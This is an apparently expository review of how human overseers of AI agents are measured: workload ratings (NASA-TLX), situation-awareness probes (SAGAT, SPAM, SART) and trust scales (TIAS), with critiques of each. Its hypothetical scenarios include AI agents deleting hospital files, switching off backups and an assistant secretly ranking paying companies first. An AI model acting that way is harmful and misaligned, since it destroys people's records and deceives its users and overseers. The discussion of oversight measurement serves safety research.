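This failure may not be decisive. The hard version needed about twice as many steps, but each step took about half as long. These averages work out to about 5.6 seconds per character in the easy version and 5.9 in the hard one, so people may not have found the hard version much more taxing. The low correlation could also be due to the MRQ, which has items on recognising faces and on touch that have little to do with typing.

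The study's design also prevented participants from comparing the two versions, which is the kind of comparison that suits NASA-TLX best. A company's reviewers are in the same position if they have used only one approval screen, so their scores may not show that the work is too hard.

### When ratings, bodily signals and performance disagree

Workload ratings often conflict with performance and with bodily signals, such as heart rate or brain activity. In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) studied how ratings and bodily signals relate in 150 people operating a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. The participants had to detect threats, notice changes or do both at once, across four scenarios. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brain and heart, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, and eye movements.

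Individual measures were reliable, and several distinguished between the scenarios, but they did not all respond to the same differences. How long people's eyes rested on one spot and an index based on brain activity showed whether people were doing one task or two. Several other measures distinguished threat detection from change detection but were worse at showing when people had to do both. The researchers looked for a general workload factor behind all the measures and found none.

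It may seem odd that measures can respond to the same change in workload and still disagree. Suppose four reviewers move from a slow stream of requests to a fast one, and we measure the rise in their NASA-TLX scores and in some bodily signal:

| Reviewer | Rise in NASA-TLX score | Rise in bodily signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 15 |
| C | 15 | 5 |
| D | 15 | 15 |

Both measures rise by 10 on average, so both detect the faster stream. But the correlation between the two columns is zero, and B is under more strain than C by one measure and less by the other. This is why Matthews and colleagues advised practitioners to be especially cautious when using several measures to judge an individual operator.

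Averages for each condition can agree much better than individual scores. In three flight-simulator experiments that Hart and Staveland included in their analysis, workload ratings and performance on a second task showed the same differences between conditions, and the ratings were the most sensitive. Such agreement could help a company decide which of two screens is more demanding, but it would not justify using NASA-TLX to identify overloaded reviewers.

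Babaei and colleagues suggest two explanations for disagreement between measures. Workload may consist of several separate demands on attention, each with its own bodily signs. People also change how they work. A reviewer who gets more requests may concentrate harder and catch just as many unsafe actions, so her effort rating would rise while her performance stayed the same. That disagreement would be informative, because it would show that she was working harder to keep her performance up. But a company could not assume this explanation whenever ratings and performance disagreed, because an inaccurate rating would also produce disagreement.

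### Why NASA-TLX is so widely used

NASA-TLX has several advantages. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, people took less than a minute to complete the six ratings and no more than two minutes to do the paired comparisons. In a task where people supervised several automated processes, scores rose from 47 for the easiest version to 73 for the most difficult. When people practised a task until their performance levelled off, their workload ratings levelled off too. In a separate study by Hart and Staveland, people repeated some tasks four weeks later, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83.

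Most of this is evidence that NASA-TLX is sensitive and reliable, not that it is valid, but it does make the index a sensible choice for comparing versions of a task. Its long record is another reason to use it. Researchers have translated it into more than a dozen languages, and Hart's survey gives many examples of where it has worked. But Hart admitted that when a study finds no difference in scores, it is almost impossible to tell whether the index missed a real difference or there was none.

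Babaei and colleagues report that NASA-TLX has been cited over 19,000 times. They also report that de Winter, after an exploratory search of the literature, suggested that this popularity might owe more to the "Matthew effect", the tendency of well-known things to attract still more attention, than to the index's validity or sensitivity. NASA's name brought the index a wide audience early on, which made it the obvious choice for later researchers, and each new study that used it reinforced that choice.

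We cannot treat the thousands of citations of NASA-TLX as independent judgements that it is a good measure, although this does not mean it is a bad one. Many researchers may have chosen it because reviewers expected it or because they wanted to compare their results with earlier ones. Its popularity may also have protected it from competition. Hart noted that researchers now use it as the benchmark for judging other measures, so a new questionnaire that disagrees with it may look wrong even if it is more accurate. Babaei and colleagues found little work on improving the index despite decades of criticism.

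Describing NASA-TLX as the industry standard is therefore not evidence that the scores reflect the workload of a company's own reviewers. The company could test this by varying the number of requests per hour, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the ratings change with it. The test should include a rate so high that reviewers start approving requests without reading them, because ratings of demand and effort are most likely to diverge at that point.

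## Do SAGAT probes measure situation awareness?

SAGAT tests what people know about a situation, whereas questionnaires such as NASA-TLX record how a task felt. Researchers can check SAGAT answers against the facts, so a high score is good evidence that someone knew what the questions covered when they answered. It is weaker evidence of situation awareness in general, because the score depends on which questions the researchers chose, and few studies have checked how consistent the scores are.

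### A SAGAT session

Endsley (1988), in *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)*, introduced the method. It starts with a task analysis, in which researchers work out what a person has to know to do the job. Suppose a supervisor watches six AI agents that maintain a hospital's computer systems, and she must stop any agent that is about to do damage. One of her goals is to prevent the loss of patient records, so she needs to know which agents are deleting files, whether backups exist and who depends on those files. The researchers turn these needs into questions, such as one for each of Endsley's three levels:

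| Level | Question | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which agents are deleting files? | The record of the agents' actions |
| Comprehension | Which of these deletions could nobody undo? | The records of deletions and backups |
| Projection | If nobody intervenes, which systems will doctors be unable to use in ten minutes? | A further ten minutes of the simulation, without the supervisor |

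AI agents may behave differently each time they start from the same point, so the researchers might have to run those ten minutes several times and decide in advance which outcomes count as correct.

Moens and colleagues compile published advice on running the session. The supervisor first has three to five practice trials. In the test, the simulation stops at random, at least two or three times per scenario. The first stop comes at least three minutes in, and later stops are three to six minutes apart. At each stop her screens go blank, and she answers about 10 to 15 questions in no more than two minutes, which allows 8 to 12 seconds for each, before the simulation resumes.

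The researchers calculate the percentage of correct answers for each question or each level. Moens and colleagues advise against combining the levels, because an average can hide a serious weakness, as it can with NASA-TLX ratings. For example, supervisors who answer 90% of the perception questions, 60% of the comprehension questions and 30% of the projection questions correctly have the same average as supervisors who score 60% at every level, but the first group seldom anticipates problems.

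A percentage score also depends on how easy the questions are to guess. If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with probability g of being right, her expected score is k + (1 − k)g. A score of 60% on yes-or-no questions therefore suggests that she knew only 20% of the answers, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

SAGAT scoring is objective, but the choice of questions is not. Moens and colleagues note that choosing them takes expert judgement and that the guidance on task analysis is largely conceptual. Two teams could therefore write quite different tests for the same supervisor, one much harder than the other.

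The researchers must also decide whether to ask about facts that the supervisor cannot know. Charles Billings, in a commentary in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), drew on Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness, which matches the real situation perfectly; attainable awareness, which is the best that anyone could achieve with the information available; and actual awareness, which is what the person has. If the hospital's screen does not show whether a backup exists, no supervisor could reliably answer the comprehension question, and the low scores would reveal a fault in the screen. Asking only about what the screen displays would be more dangerous, because supervisors could then score 95% with a screen that gives them no information about backups.

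### SPAM and SART

In SPAM, the simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible. The researcher offers one question at a time, and the supervisor can wait until she is ready to answer. The researcher records whether the supervisor answers correctly and how long she takes. Speed matters because she can look up the answer. If she already knows which agents are deleting files, or knows where to look, she should answer faster than someone who has to search.

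In SART, people rate their own awareness on numerical scales after the trial and answer no factual questions. The same items suit almost any job, so SART is much easier to use than SAGAT, which needs a new set of questions for each kind of work. But Moens and colleagues point out that such general items give little detail about what went wrong. A single rating at the end also cannot show when the supervisor lost track of the agents.

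### What the sensitivity figures count

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) combined the results of 243 studies. It reported a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for real-time probes, which, like SPAM questions, are asked while the task continues.

These are percentages of studies, each of which compared conditions or groups in which awareness should differ, such as an old display and a new one, or novices and experts. A study counted as a success if the measure detected the expected difference. The 94% is therefore not the share of questions that people answered correctly, or the share of people whom SAGAT correctly classifies as aware or unaware.

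The figure also covers only 64 studies, which Moens and colleagues say used SAGAT as intended, with freezes, separate analysis of questions or levels, and enough participants. Across all 152 studies, SAGAT succeeded in 85.5%, or about 130. About 60 of these successes came from the 64 studies, so SAGAT succeeded in about 80% of the other 88. Some of those 88 studies asked questions only at the end of a trial, stopped the trial just once or twice, or combined all the answers into one score.

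The improvement from 85.5% to 94% suggests that following the procedure helps, but some of it may be due to the number of participants, since small studies often miss real differences whichever measure they use.

SAGAT's lead over SPAM is 30 percentage points with the 94% figure but only 21.5 with the 85.5% figure. The two sets of studies may also have differed in ways other than the measure they used. If researchers tended to use SPAM when they expected smaller differences, it would have a lower success rate even if it were just as good. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning people to SAGAT or SPAM within the same experiment.

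The percentages for less common methods are even harder to interpret. SACRI, a version of SAGAT for control rooms, has a sensitivity of 75%, but this represents three of only four studies, so one more success among them would have made it 100%.

Counting successes also leaves out the size of the difference. With enough participants, a study could count as a success because a new screen raised correct answers from 70% to 72%, which might make no practical difference to the hospital. And if the new screen is no better than the old one, finding no difference is the correct result, but the study still counts against SAGAT.

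The figures do not show how often SAGAT shows differences that aren't there. A measure that always showed a difference would have 100% sensitivity and be useless. False findings become more likely when researchers analyse many questions separately. If there is no real difference and each question has a 5% chance of showing one by accident, the chance that at least one of ten independent questions will show one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A study that claimed success because one question out of ten showed a difference would be weak evidence for SAGAT. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating, before they see the results, which questions should show a difference.

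A new screen could also raise scores just by making supervisors more alert. The researchers could check for this by including questions about things the new screen displays no better than the old one. Scores on those questions should stay the same unless the supervisors have become more alert.

### Interruption and memory

SAGAT's repeated freezes might disrupt the task. Moens and colleagues report that Endsley found no negative effect on performance or workload in any of the 11 SAGAT studies that had checked for one, whereas six of the 15 SPAM studies found one. This is surprising because SPAM was supposed to be less disruptive, and one study of construction work did find it less intrusive than SAGAT. SPAM may be disruptive because people have to answer its questions during the task, while SAGAT stops the task first.

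Even if a freeze leaves performance unchanged, it could still alter awareness, because the questions may prompt people to recall or notice things. If researchers ask the hospital supervisor about backups at the first freeze, she may start checking them and score higher at the second than she otherwise would have. Moens and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out whether SAGAT changes the awareness it measures. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of the supervisors about backups at the first freeze and all of them at the second. If those who had heard the question before did better, that would show that the test had changed what they paid attention to.

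Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) provide some indirect evidence in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*. They tested 17 trainees who were learning to coordinate the rescue of missing or captured people. The trainees took part in five simulated scenarios, each of which stopped three times for the same seven questions in the same order. This repetition should have made it easy to learn what to look for. Scores did not rise steadily, and the researchers concluded that repeating the questions had not caused a learning effect. But they had designed the scenarios to become progressively harder, which could have hidden any effect of learning on the scores.

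SAGAT may also rely too much on memory, because people answer with their screens blank. The hospital supervisor might never memorise which agents are deleting files if she can see this at a glance. She would then fail the perception question, even though she could find the answer whenever she needed it.

Endsley replies that SAGAT does not depend heavily on memory. Her meta-analysis found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. This is evidence that SAGAT is not just a memory test, but it does not fully answer the objection, because even a supervisor with an excellent memory may leave information on the screen instead of memorising it.

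A freeze can also make awareness look better than it was. In *Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review for the US Air Force, Fracker (1991) distinguished between momentary and reflective awareness, comparing a general on the battlefield, who must grasp what is happening under pressure, with an armchair general, who has plenty of time to think. During the task, the supervisor may have noticed that one agent was deleting files and another had switched off the backups, but not put the two facts together. If she first connects them when the researcher asks which deletions nobody could undo, she will answer correctly even though she had not understood the danger while the agents were running. A short time limit for each question reduces this problem but makes it harder for slow readers to show what they know.

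### SPAM's deferred answers

SPAM avoids blank screens, but Endsley argued that people can bias its results by postponing questions until they are less busy. Suppose the supervisor would answer 50% of questions correctly in busy periods and 90% in quiet ones. If she answers five questions in each, her expected score is 70%. If she postpones the five busy-period questions until a quiet period, her expected score rises to 90%. The researcher then learns nothing about her awareness in busy periods, when she is most likely to miss a dangerous deletion.

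People also differ in how they trade speed for accuracy. One supervisor may answer at once from memory and be wrong, while another checks the screen and gives the right answer five seconds later. It isn't obvious how to decide which of them was more aware. Reporting speed and accuracy separately at least lets readers see the trade-off, and the researcher can also report how long each person put off each question.

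SPAM scores correlate with workload, and Endsley counted this against the method. If busy people answer slowly even when they know the answer, their response times partly measure how busy they are. But some link between workload and awareness is expected. Fracker proposed that when a situation becomes harder to track, a valid measure should show less awareness unless people put in more effort. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), the awareness of people operating unmanned vehicles in an inspection task fell by about 20% as workload increased. A correlation with workload could therefore mean that SPAM is measuring awareness correctly, workload by mistake, or both.

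A researcher could separate the effects of workload and reduced awareness on response times by including some questions that every supervisor knows the answer to, such as the name of the hospital. If supervisors answer even these more slowly in busy periods, that delay reflects workload. Any additional delay on questions about the agents would be better evidence of reduced awareness.

### Are the scores reliable?

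A score can be valid only if it is reasonably reliable. Fracker gives the standard definition, in which a score is the sum of a true score T and a random error e that is unrelated to it. Then

reliability = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(e)],

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely values spread. If half of the variance in supervisors' scores comes from random error, the reliability is 0.5.

Moens and colleagues found little evidence about SAGAT's reliability. One review they covered looked for such evidence in five studies and found it in only two. The results were positive, but the reviewers rated the evidence as low quality. In another study, of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.373 to 0.723. Alpha estimates reliability from how closely the answers to different questions correlate, and researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value. Moens and colleagues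 found no evidence about the reliability of real-time probes, including SPAM.

In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any other quantity cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If 0.373 is a fair estimate of reliability here, the scores' correlation with missed deletions could be no stronger than 0.61, even if awareness itself predicted missed deletions perfectly.

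However, a low alpha may be less damaging for SAGAT than for a questionnaire. Questionnaire items usually ask about the same thing in different words, whereas SAGAT questions ask about different facts. A supervisor may watch deletions closely and ignore backups, so she will answer questions about deletions better than questions about backups, even though each answer accurately reflects what she knows. A more informative test would be to write two equivalent sets of questions, ask both at the same stop, and see whether the same supervisors do well on each.

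Fracker's advice on reliability also seems to conflict with the advice to analyse each level separately. He preferred totals and averages to profiles, which compare a person's scores on different things, such as perception and projection. If supervisors' scores for these two levels are equally spread, each have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.5, their sum has a reliability of 0.8, but their difference has a reliability of only 0.4. Subtraction removes much of what the scores have in common but leaves their errors.

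Which advice to follow depends on the purpose. To compare two screens, the hospital can look at each level separately, because the errors of individual supervisors tend to cancel out in each screen's average. To tell one supervisor that she is good at perception but poor at projection, it needs many more questions than a single session provides. Otherwise it could send her for training because of a run of unlucky answers.

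### Wrong beliefs

The usual scoring counts correct answers and may ignore false beliefs. Suppose three of the six agents are deleting files and the supervisor names all six. A scorer who counted only correct identifications would give her full marks, but she also holds three false beliefs and might waste time stopping agents that are doing no harm.

Saner and colleagues tried to correct for this kind of error. Their first question asked trainees how many incidents they were aware of. The remaining questions asked for details of each one, such as who was in charge of the rescue and how severe the threat was. They then scaled down the average score on the remaining questions by the error in the first answer:

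corrected score = average score × (1 − |reported − actual| / actual).

If there were three incidents and a trainee reported four, the multiplier was 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, so an average of 0.60 would become 0.40. Across all trainees, the correction lowered the mean score from 0.27 to 0.21.

False beliefs explain only part of this fall. The researchers also removed the first question from the average because they thought it had artificially raised the score. The correction penalises people for leaving out incidents as well as for imagining them, so a trainee who reported two incidents instead of three had the same multiplier as one who reported four. If a trainee missed one real incident and imagined another, he would still report three, and the formula would not reduce his score.

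For the hospital, it would be clearer to report separately the share of real deletions that supervisors identified and the number of deletions they imagined. A missed deletion may destroy records, while an imagined one is more likely to cause delay.

Saner and colleagues also measured how far pairs of trainees shared the same awareness, and here the correction reduced the mean from 0.60 to 0.40. For each question, they calculated the similarity between two people's scores, p₁ and p₂, as

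1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂).

This explains how pairs could average 0.60 when individuals averaged only 0.27. If both trainees scored 0.2 on a question, their similarity would be 1, the maximum, even though both were mostly wrong and might have been right about different incidents. A high score for shared awareness is therefore reassuring only if the individual scores are also high.

The researchers also had difficulty determining the correct answers. They relied on the exercise coordinator, who was also feeding new information to the teams, so they used only seven questions. Some questions had several valid answers and required subjective judgement. A company testing AI supervisors should be able to get more of the correct answers from the agents' records, but it would still need people to judge which actions were dangerous.

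### Why self-ratings disagree with probes

If SART and SAGAT both measured situation awareness, people who scored high on one would tend to score high on the other. Moens and colleagues report that a few studies found moderate correlations between SART and factual probes, but most found no significant correlation.

One reason is that people often do not know what they have missed. A supervisor who has not noticed that an agent switched off the backups has no reason to lower her rating of her own awareness. Her rating may even be higher than that of a colleague who noticed the change and now wonders what else is wrong.

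SART ratings may therefore reflect confidence more than knowledge. Some of the best evidence comes from a study using QUASA, a technique that records both whether people answer correctly and how confident they are. SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased. This is only one study, but its result is hard to reconcile with SART measuring what people know.

Other factors may weaken the agreement further. Knowing how the trial turned out can influence people's ratings. SART ratings have also correlated with NASA-TLX scores, which suggests that SART partly reflects workload.

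Endsley attributes the disagreement between SAGAT and SART to SART's low validity. But disagreement alone cannot show which measure is at fault, and SAGAT does not always agree with other measures either. Moens and colleagues describe ten studies that compared SAGAT or a variant with eye-tracking, of which only four found a significant correlation with at least one eye-tracking measure. People can look at something without understanding it, so this is not a serious problem for SAGAT, but it means that there is no agreed standard against which to check both SAGAT and SART. Task performance is a possible standard, and *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that it had a moderate positive association with situation awareness, but researchers dispute how well situation awareness scores predict it.

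The stronger argument for SAGAT is that its questions have right and wrong answers. If a supervisor says that no agent is deleting files when three are, she is unaware of the deletions, however she rates herself. SART could still be useful alongside SAGAT as a measure of confidence. Moens and colleagues note that people need an accurate sense of their own awareness to monitor a system well. A supervisor with low SAGAT scores and high SART ratings may be more dangerous than one who scores low on both, because she sees no need to check.

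### Who gathered the evidence

Moens and colleagues call SAGAT the current gold standard for measuring situation awareness. They acknowledge that the evidence for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. The evidence against self-ratings also comes from one of her reviews. Their endorsement is not independent support, because they summarised other reviews and did not test the method again.

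The evidence still has value, because Endsley's reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers across a wide range of fields, and she could not have controlled their results. But a reviewer has to make many judgements, such as which differences a theory predicts, whether a study had enough participants and whether it used SAGAT as intended. Someone who believes in the method could unintentionally make these judgements in its favour. Other researchers have criticised one of her reviews for selecting significant results in a way that can exaggerate how well awareness scores predict performance.

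The studies may make SAGAT look better than it is. Moens and colleagues suggest that published studies may use better questions than unpublished studies or industry tests. A company that writes its own questions quickly cannot assume that they will be as sensitive as those in the 64 studies. Moens and colleagues also note that researchers often judge other methods by how well they agree with SAGAT or with Endsley's three-level model, which gives SAGAT an advantage over methods that measure different aspects of awareness.

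An independent team could address the concern about Endsley's judgements by deciding, before seeing any results, which of the same studies had used SAGAT properly and what differences to expect, and then counting the successes. To check a company's own test, outsiders would need to see its questions, which Moens and colleagues recommend publishing every time. A critic could then point out, for example, that none of the hospital's questions covered backups.

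## What does a score on a trust-in-automation scale show?

A score on a trust scale shows how favourable someone's opinion of a system is. The most widely used scale, the TIAS, clearly distinguishes good systems from bad ones when people read descriptions of them. Unlike a SAGAT question, though, a question about trust has no right answer. The score cannot show whether the opinion is justified, because that depends on how well the system works, which the questionnaire does not measure.

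### How Jian and colleagues built the TIAS

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) started from what people mean by "trust", whereas earlier researchers had based trust questionnaires on their own theories. Researchers usually cite the journal version, from 2000. The team collected 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each word was related to trust, and described trust and distrust in their own words. The team added words from these descriptions and dropped many that were unrelated or ambiguous, which left 96.

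Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some thought about trust in general, some about trust between people and some about trust in automated systems. The researchers kept 30 words. Another 30 people then rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky", but only ten of them did so with automated systems in mind.

The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, and wrote one statement for each of 12 groups of words. "Deception", "lie", "cheat" and four similar words became "The system is deceptive". "Honesty", "reliability", "friendship", "love" and two others became "The system is reliable". "Familiarity" formed its own group and became "I am familiar with the system". The students had classed familiarity as unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept it because earlier questionnaires had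 used it. The 120 raters later put it among the five words most related to trust in automation.

Experts who reviewed the TIAS for the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, found that it met six of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. They noted that Jian and colleagues had not defined trust, had tested words rather than statements, and had not explained how they turned the words into statements. The statements also seem to be based on the word groups for trust between people rather than trust in machines. This may not matter much, since the analysis put the words in a very similar order for both (a correlation of 0.89).

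### Scoring and positive bias

The first five statements on the form express distrust and the other seven express trust. People rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some researchers calculate separate averages for distrust and trust. Others reverse the distrust ratings, so that 2 becomes 6, and average all 12:

score = [Σ(8 − distrust rating) + Σ(trust rating)] / 12.

Reversing the ratings gives some protection against careless answers. A reviewer who ticked 7 for everything would score 4.5, only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

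Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the survey skews ratings towards the positive end, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. This bias doesn't necessarily distort a comparison of two systems, but a company that required an average score of at least 5 might pass a system because of it.

Changing the form creates other problems. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering parts of it. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) left out the familiarity statement and used a five-point scale. A 4 on that scale is proportionally as far from the bottom as a 5.5 on the original. The paper also reports reversing items 6 to 11 so that high scores would indicate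 trust. In the published order, these items already express trust, so reversing them would make high scores on them indicate distrust, unless the researchers had also rearranged the form.

### The 2025 validation study

Jian and colleagues acknowledged that their scale, the TIAS, still needed validating. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested it for AI in two studies of 270 people each, all in the United States. Each person read a short description of one AI system, completed the TIAS and answered three questions about whether they intended to use the system.

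One study varied how well the systems performed. For example, some people read that an assistant had recommended a phone plan with poor reception and too little data, while others read that it had found them the best plan. The other study varied the systems' integrity. In the worse version, the assistant put companies that had paid for a higher position at the top of its list without telling the user.

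The researchers then used regression, a method for predicting one quantity from several others, to predict people's intentions. They first entered age, gender, education, general tendencies to trust machines and people, and the version of the vignette each person had read. They added the TIAS score last.

| What varied | System | Average TIAS score, worse version | Average TIAS score, better version | d | Variation in intentions explained without TIAS | Variation explained with TIAS |
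|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Self-driving car | 2.95 | 4.55 | 1.6 | 35% | 77% |
| Performance | Phone-plan assistant | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 | 42% | 73% |
| Performance | Medical diagnosis app | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 | 64% | 88% |
| Integrity | Self-driving car | 3.03 | 4.78 | 1.6 | 32% | 70% |
| Integrity | Phone-plan assistant | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.5 | 54% | 74% |
| Integrity | Flight-booking app | 3.18 | 4.83 | 1.5 | 49% | 80% |

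Here d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.6 means about 95% of people who read the better version scored above the average for the worse one. These are very large differences, but the vignettes also differed greatly. The results do not show whether TIAS scores would differ between an agent that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 97% of the time.

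Scores also depended on people's general tendency to trust machines. When the system performed well, people with a stronger tendency gave it higher scores, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.67. When it performed badly, the correlations were close to zero, perhaps because the failure mattered more than people's general attitudes. A high score for a system that seems to work well may therefore partly reflect the reviewer's general trust in machines.

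The figures of 70% to 88% in the last column are the variation explained by the whole regression model, not by the TIAS alone. Adding the TIAS score increased the explained variation by 20 to 42 percentage points. This may understate the score's importance, because a bad vignette presumably lowers people's intentions partly by lowering their trust, and that effect already counted towards the vignette's share.

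But the questions about trust and intention were also very similar. Someone who has just given a high rating to "I can trust the system" is likely to agree a minute later that they would follow its recommendation. Answers to that one trust item correlated with intentions at 0.81 to 0.92, and some of this correlation may come from people's wish to be consistent.

More importantly, nobody in these studies used any of the systems. Intending to use a system described in a vignette differs from relying on it in a real task, where people have to accept or reject actual outputs and may be busy or tired. A reviewer could intend to check every payment that an AI agent proposes, then approve 50 in a row because the queue is long. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions and call for studies of actual behaviour. Jian and colleagues proposed such a test in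 1998, in which researchers would make a system worse while people were using it and see whether users both relied on it less and gave it lower trust scores.

### The three-item version

Twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues also developed a short version, the S-TIAS. It keeps only "I am confident in [the system]", "I can trust [the system]" and "[The system] is reliable". They chose these items because answers to them correlated strongly with the full score and with people's intentions.

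Researchers tested the S-TIAS, a three-item version of the full scale, in two studies of a phone-plan assistant. One study varied the assistant's performance and had 182 participants, and the other varied its integrity and had 180. About half of each group completed the full scale and the rest completed the S-TIAS. The S-TIAS distinguished good assistants from bad ones at least as well as the full scale, with d values of 2.1 and 1.9, compared with 1.6 and 1.8. Regression models that included the S-TIAS explained 85% and 88% of the variation in intentions, compared with 80% and 76% for the full scale. Some of this success was to be expected because the researchers had chosen the three items partly for their links with intentions, though they confirmed it with new participants.

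Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable, so a company could not apply a limit set using one version to the other. For the assistant that performed badly, the average score was 3.45 on the full scale but 2.66 on the S-TIAS.

The S-TIAS also leaves out every statement about deception, harm and integrity. Its scores still reflected the assistant's hidden sponsorship, so people's views of a system's integrity affect their general trust in it. But if reviewers gave an AI agent a low score, the company could not tell whether they thought it was incompetent or dishonest. That matters because better training might fix incompetence, but the company might need an independent record of the agent's actions if the problem is dishonesty.

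### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as two ends of one scale because the more closely people associated a word with trust, the less closely they associated it with distrust, with correlations of about −0.95. This shows that the words have opposite meanings, but it doesn't rule out someone both trusting and distrusting the same system. A friend can be generous with her time and mean with her money, for example, even though "generous" and "mean" are opposites.

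Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested the idea with 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In one video the system worked well, and in the other it failed. The failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed, among other things, that the sky is brown. The researchers used factor analysis to check whether one underlying quantity could explain the TIAS ratings.

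A one-factor model fit the responses poorly. It scored 0.157 on a standard measure of misfit, where Scharowski and colleagues wanted a value below 0.06. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust scored 0.110 after they dropped the statements about wariness and familiarity. This was better but still poor, and some of the improvement may have come from dropping the two statements. They recommend reporting trust and distrust separately and never combining them.

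McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they concluded that the 12 items are similar enough to average into a single score. They point out that the second factor might be an effect of wording, since all the statements in it are negative. Researchers could test this by adding a statement such as "The system is unreliable". If people's answers to it correlated more strongly with their answers about deception than with their answers about reliability, the wording would be at least partly responsible for the second factor.

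Until researchers settle this, reporting both averages is safer, because a combined score can hide an important difference. Suppose one reviewer has just started working with an AI agent, and her ratings average 2 for both trust and distrust. Another has seen the agent handle files well and payments badly, and his ratings average 4 for trust and 4.8 for distrust. Both have a combined score of 3.67, although she has little basis for an opinion and he knows the agent has both strengths and weaknesses. Scharowski and colleagues argue that trusting a system for some tasks and distrusting it for others can be the best outcome.

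### Newer scales

Moritz Körber published a precursor of the scales for AI, a 19-item questionnaire, in 2019. Its topics include the system's reliability, whether users can understand the system, whether its developers are trustworthy and whether users already know similar systems. This range may help a company find out why its reviewers trust an agent. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, the questionnaire meets eight of the 13 guidelines, including a definition of trust, but Körber added two of the items after he had finished the analysis.

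Scharowski and colleagues also tested an eight-item scale for AI that Robert Hoffman and colleagues published in 2023. A single factor fitted it well, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with the trust items of the TIAS, so the two appear to measure much the same thing. Hoffman's scale does not measure distrust separately. Seven of its eight statements are favourable, so people who tend to agree with any statement will get high scores. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reduced this risk by rewording three of the statements, for example changing "very predictable" to "very unpredictable".

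Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, developed a 16-item scale for non-experts who use AI for medical support, such as predicting cancer. Their process addressed some of the gaps in the development of the TIAS. Experts reviewed the statements, members of the public explained how they understood them, and the researchers checked whether answers were stable over time. But a company cannot assume the scale would work equally well for trained reviewers, who know more about how the system fails.

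*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a six-item scale that measures how well people think they can predict a system's behaviour. Researchers can compare these ratings with how well people actually predict it. In a study of 200 people using a system that classified the sentiment of text, explanations of the system's outputs changed people's ratings but not the accuracy of their predictions. Making the system more random reduced their accuracy without lowering their ratings.

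People who gave the system higher predictability ratings predicted it better, but people who trusted it more predicted it worse. Although this is one study of one kind of system, it shows why a company should not assume that reviewers who trust an agent understand it.

### Why a high score is not a safety result

Suppose Ana and Ben each oversee an AI system that produces 1,000 outputs a day. Ana's system is right 99% of the time and Ben's is right 80% of the time, but Ana and Ben both score 5.5 on the TIAS. Assume that, because their trust is equal, each checks 300 outputs at random, finds every fault in those, and accepts the other 700 unchecked.

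| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| TIAS score | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| System is right | 99% of the time | 80% of the time |
| Faulty outputs a day | 10 | 200 |
| Faults that get through | 7 | 140 |
| Checks for each fault found | 100 | 5 |

Ben misses 20 times as many faults as Ana, and their scores don't show this. The consequences of a fault matter too. Ben's 140 missed faults might be tolerable if they were spelling mistakes, but even Ana's seven would be unacceptable if each destroyed a patient's records.

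Neither a rise nor a fall in a trust score is therefore always an improvement. If a new screen raised Ben's score to 6.5 and he checked fewer outputs as a result, even more faults would get through. If Ana's score fell to 3 and she checked everything, she would catch seven more faults a day but would have to make 700 more checks.

It is also unclear what counts as a high score. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, a chatbot that answered every question correctly averaged only 4.53 out of 7 on the trust items. "Extremely reliable" can mean different things for different systems. Someone might use the phrase for a spelling checker that is right 99% of the time, but not for a parachute that opens 99% of the time.

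### What a measure of calibrated trust needs

To check whether trust is calibrated, a company needs to know how often the system is right and to measure trust in the same unit. For example, it could ask Ana and Ben how many of the next 100 outputs they expect to be right. If both say 95, Ana's estimate is 4 points too low and Ben's is 15 points too high, a difference that their TIAS scores did not show.

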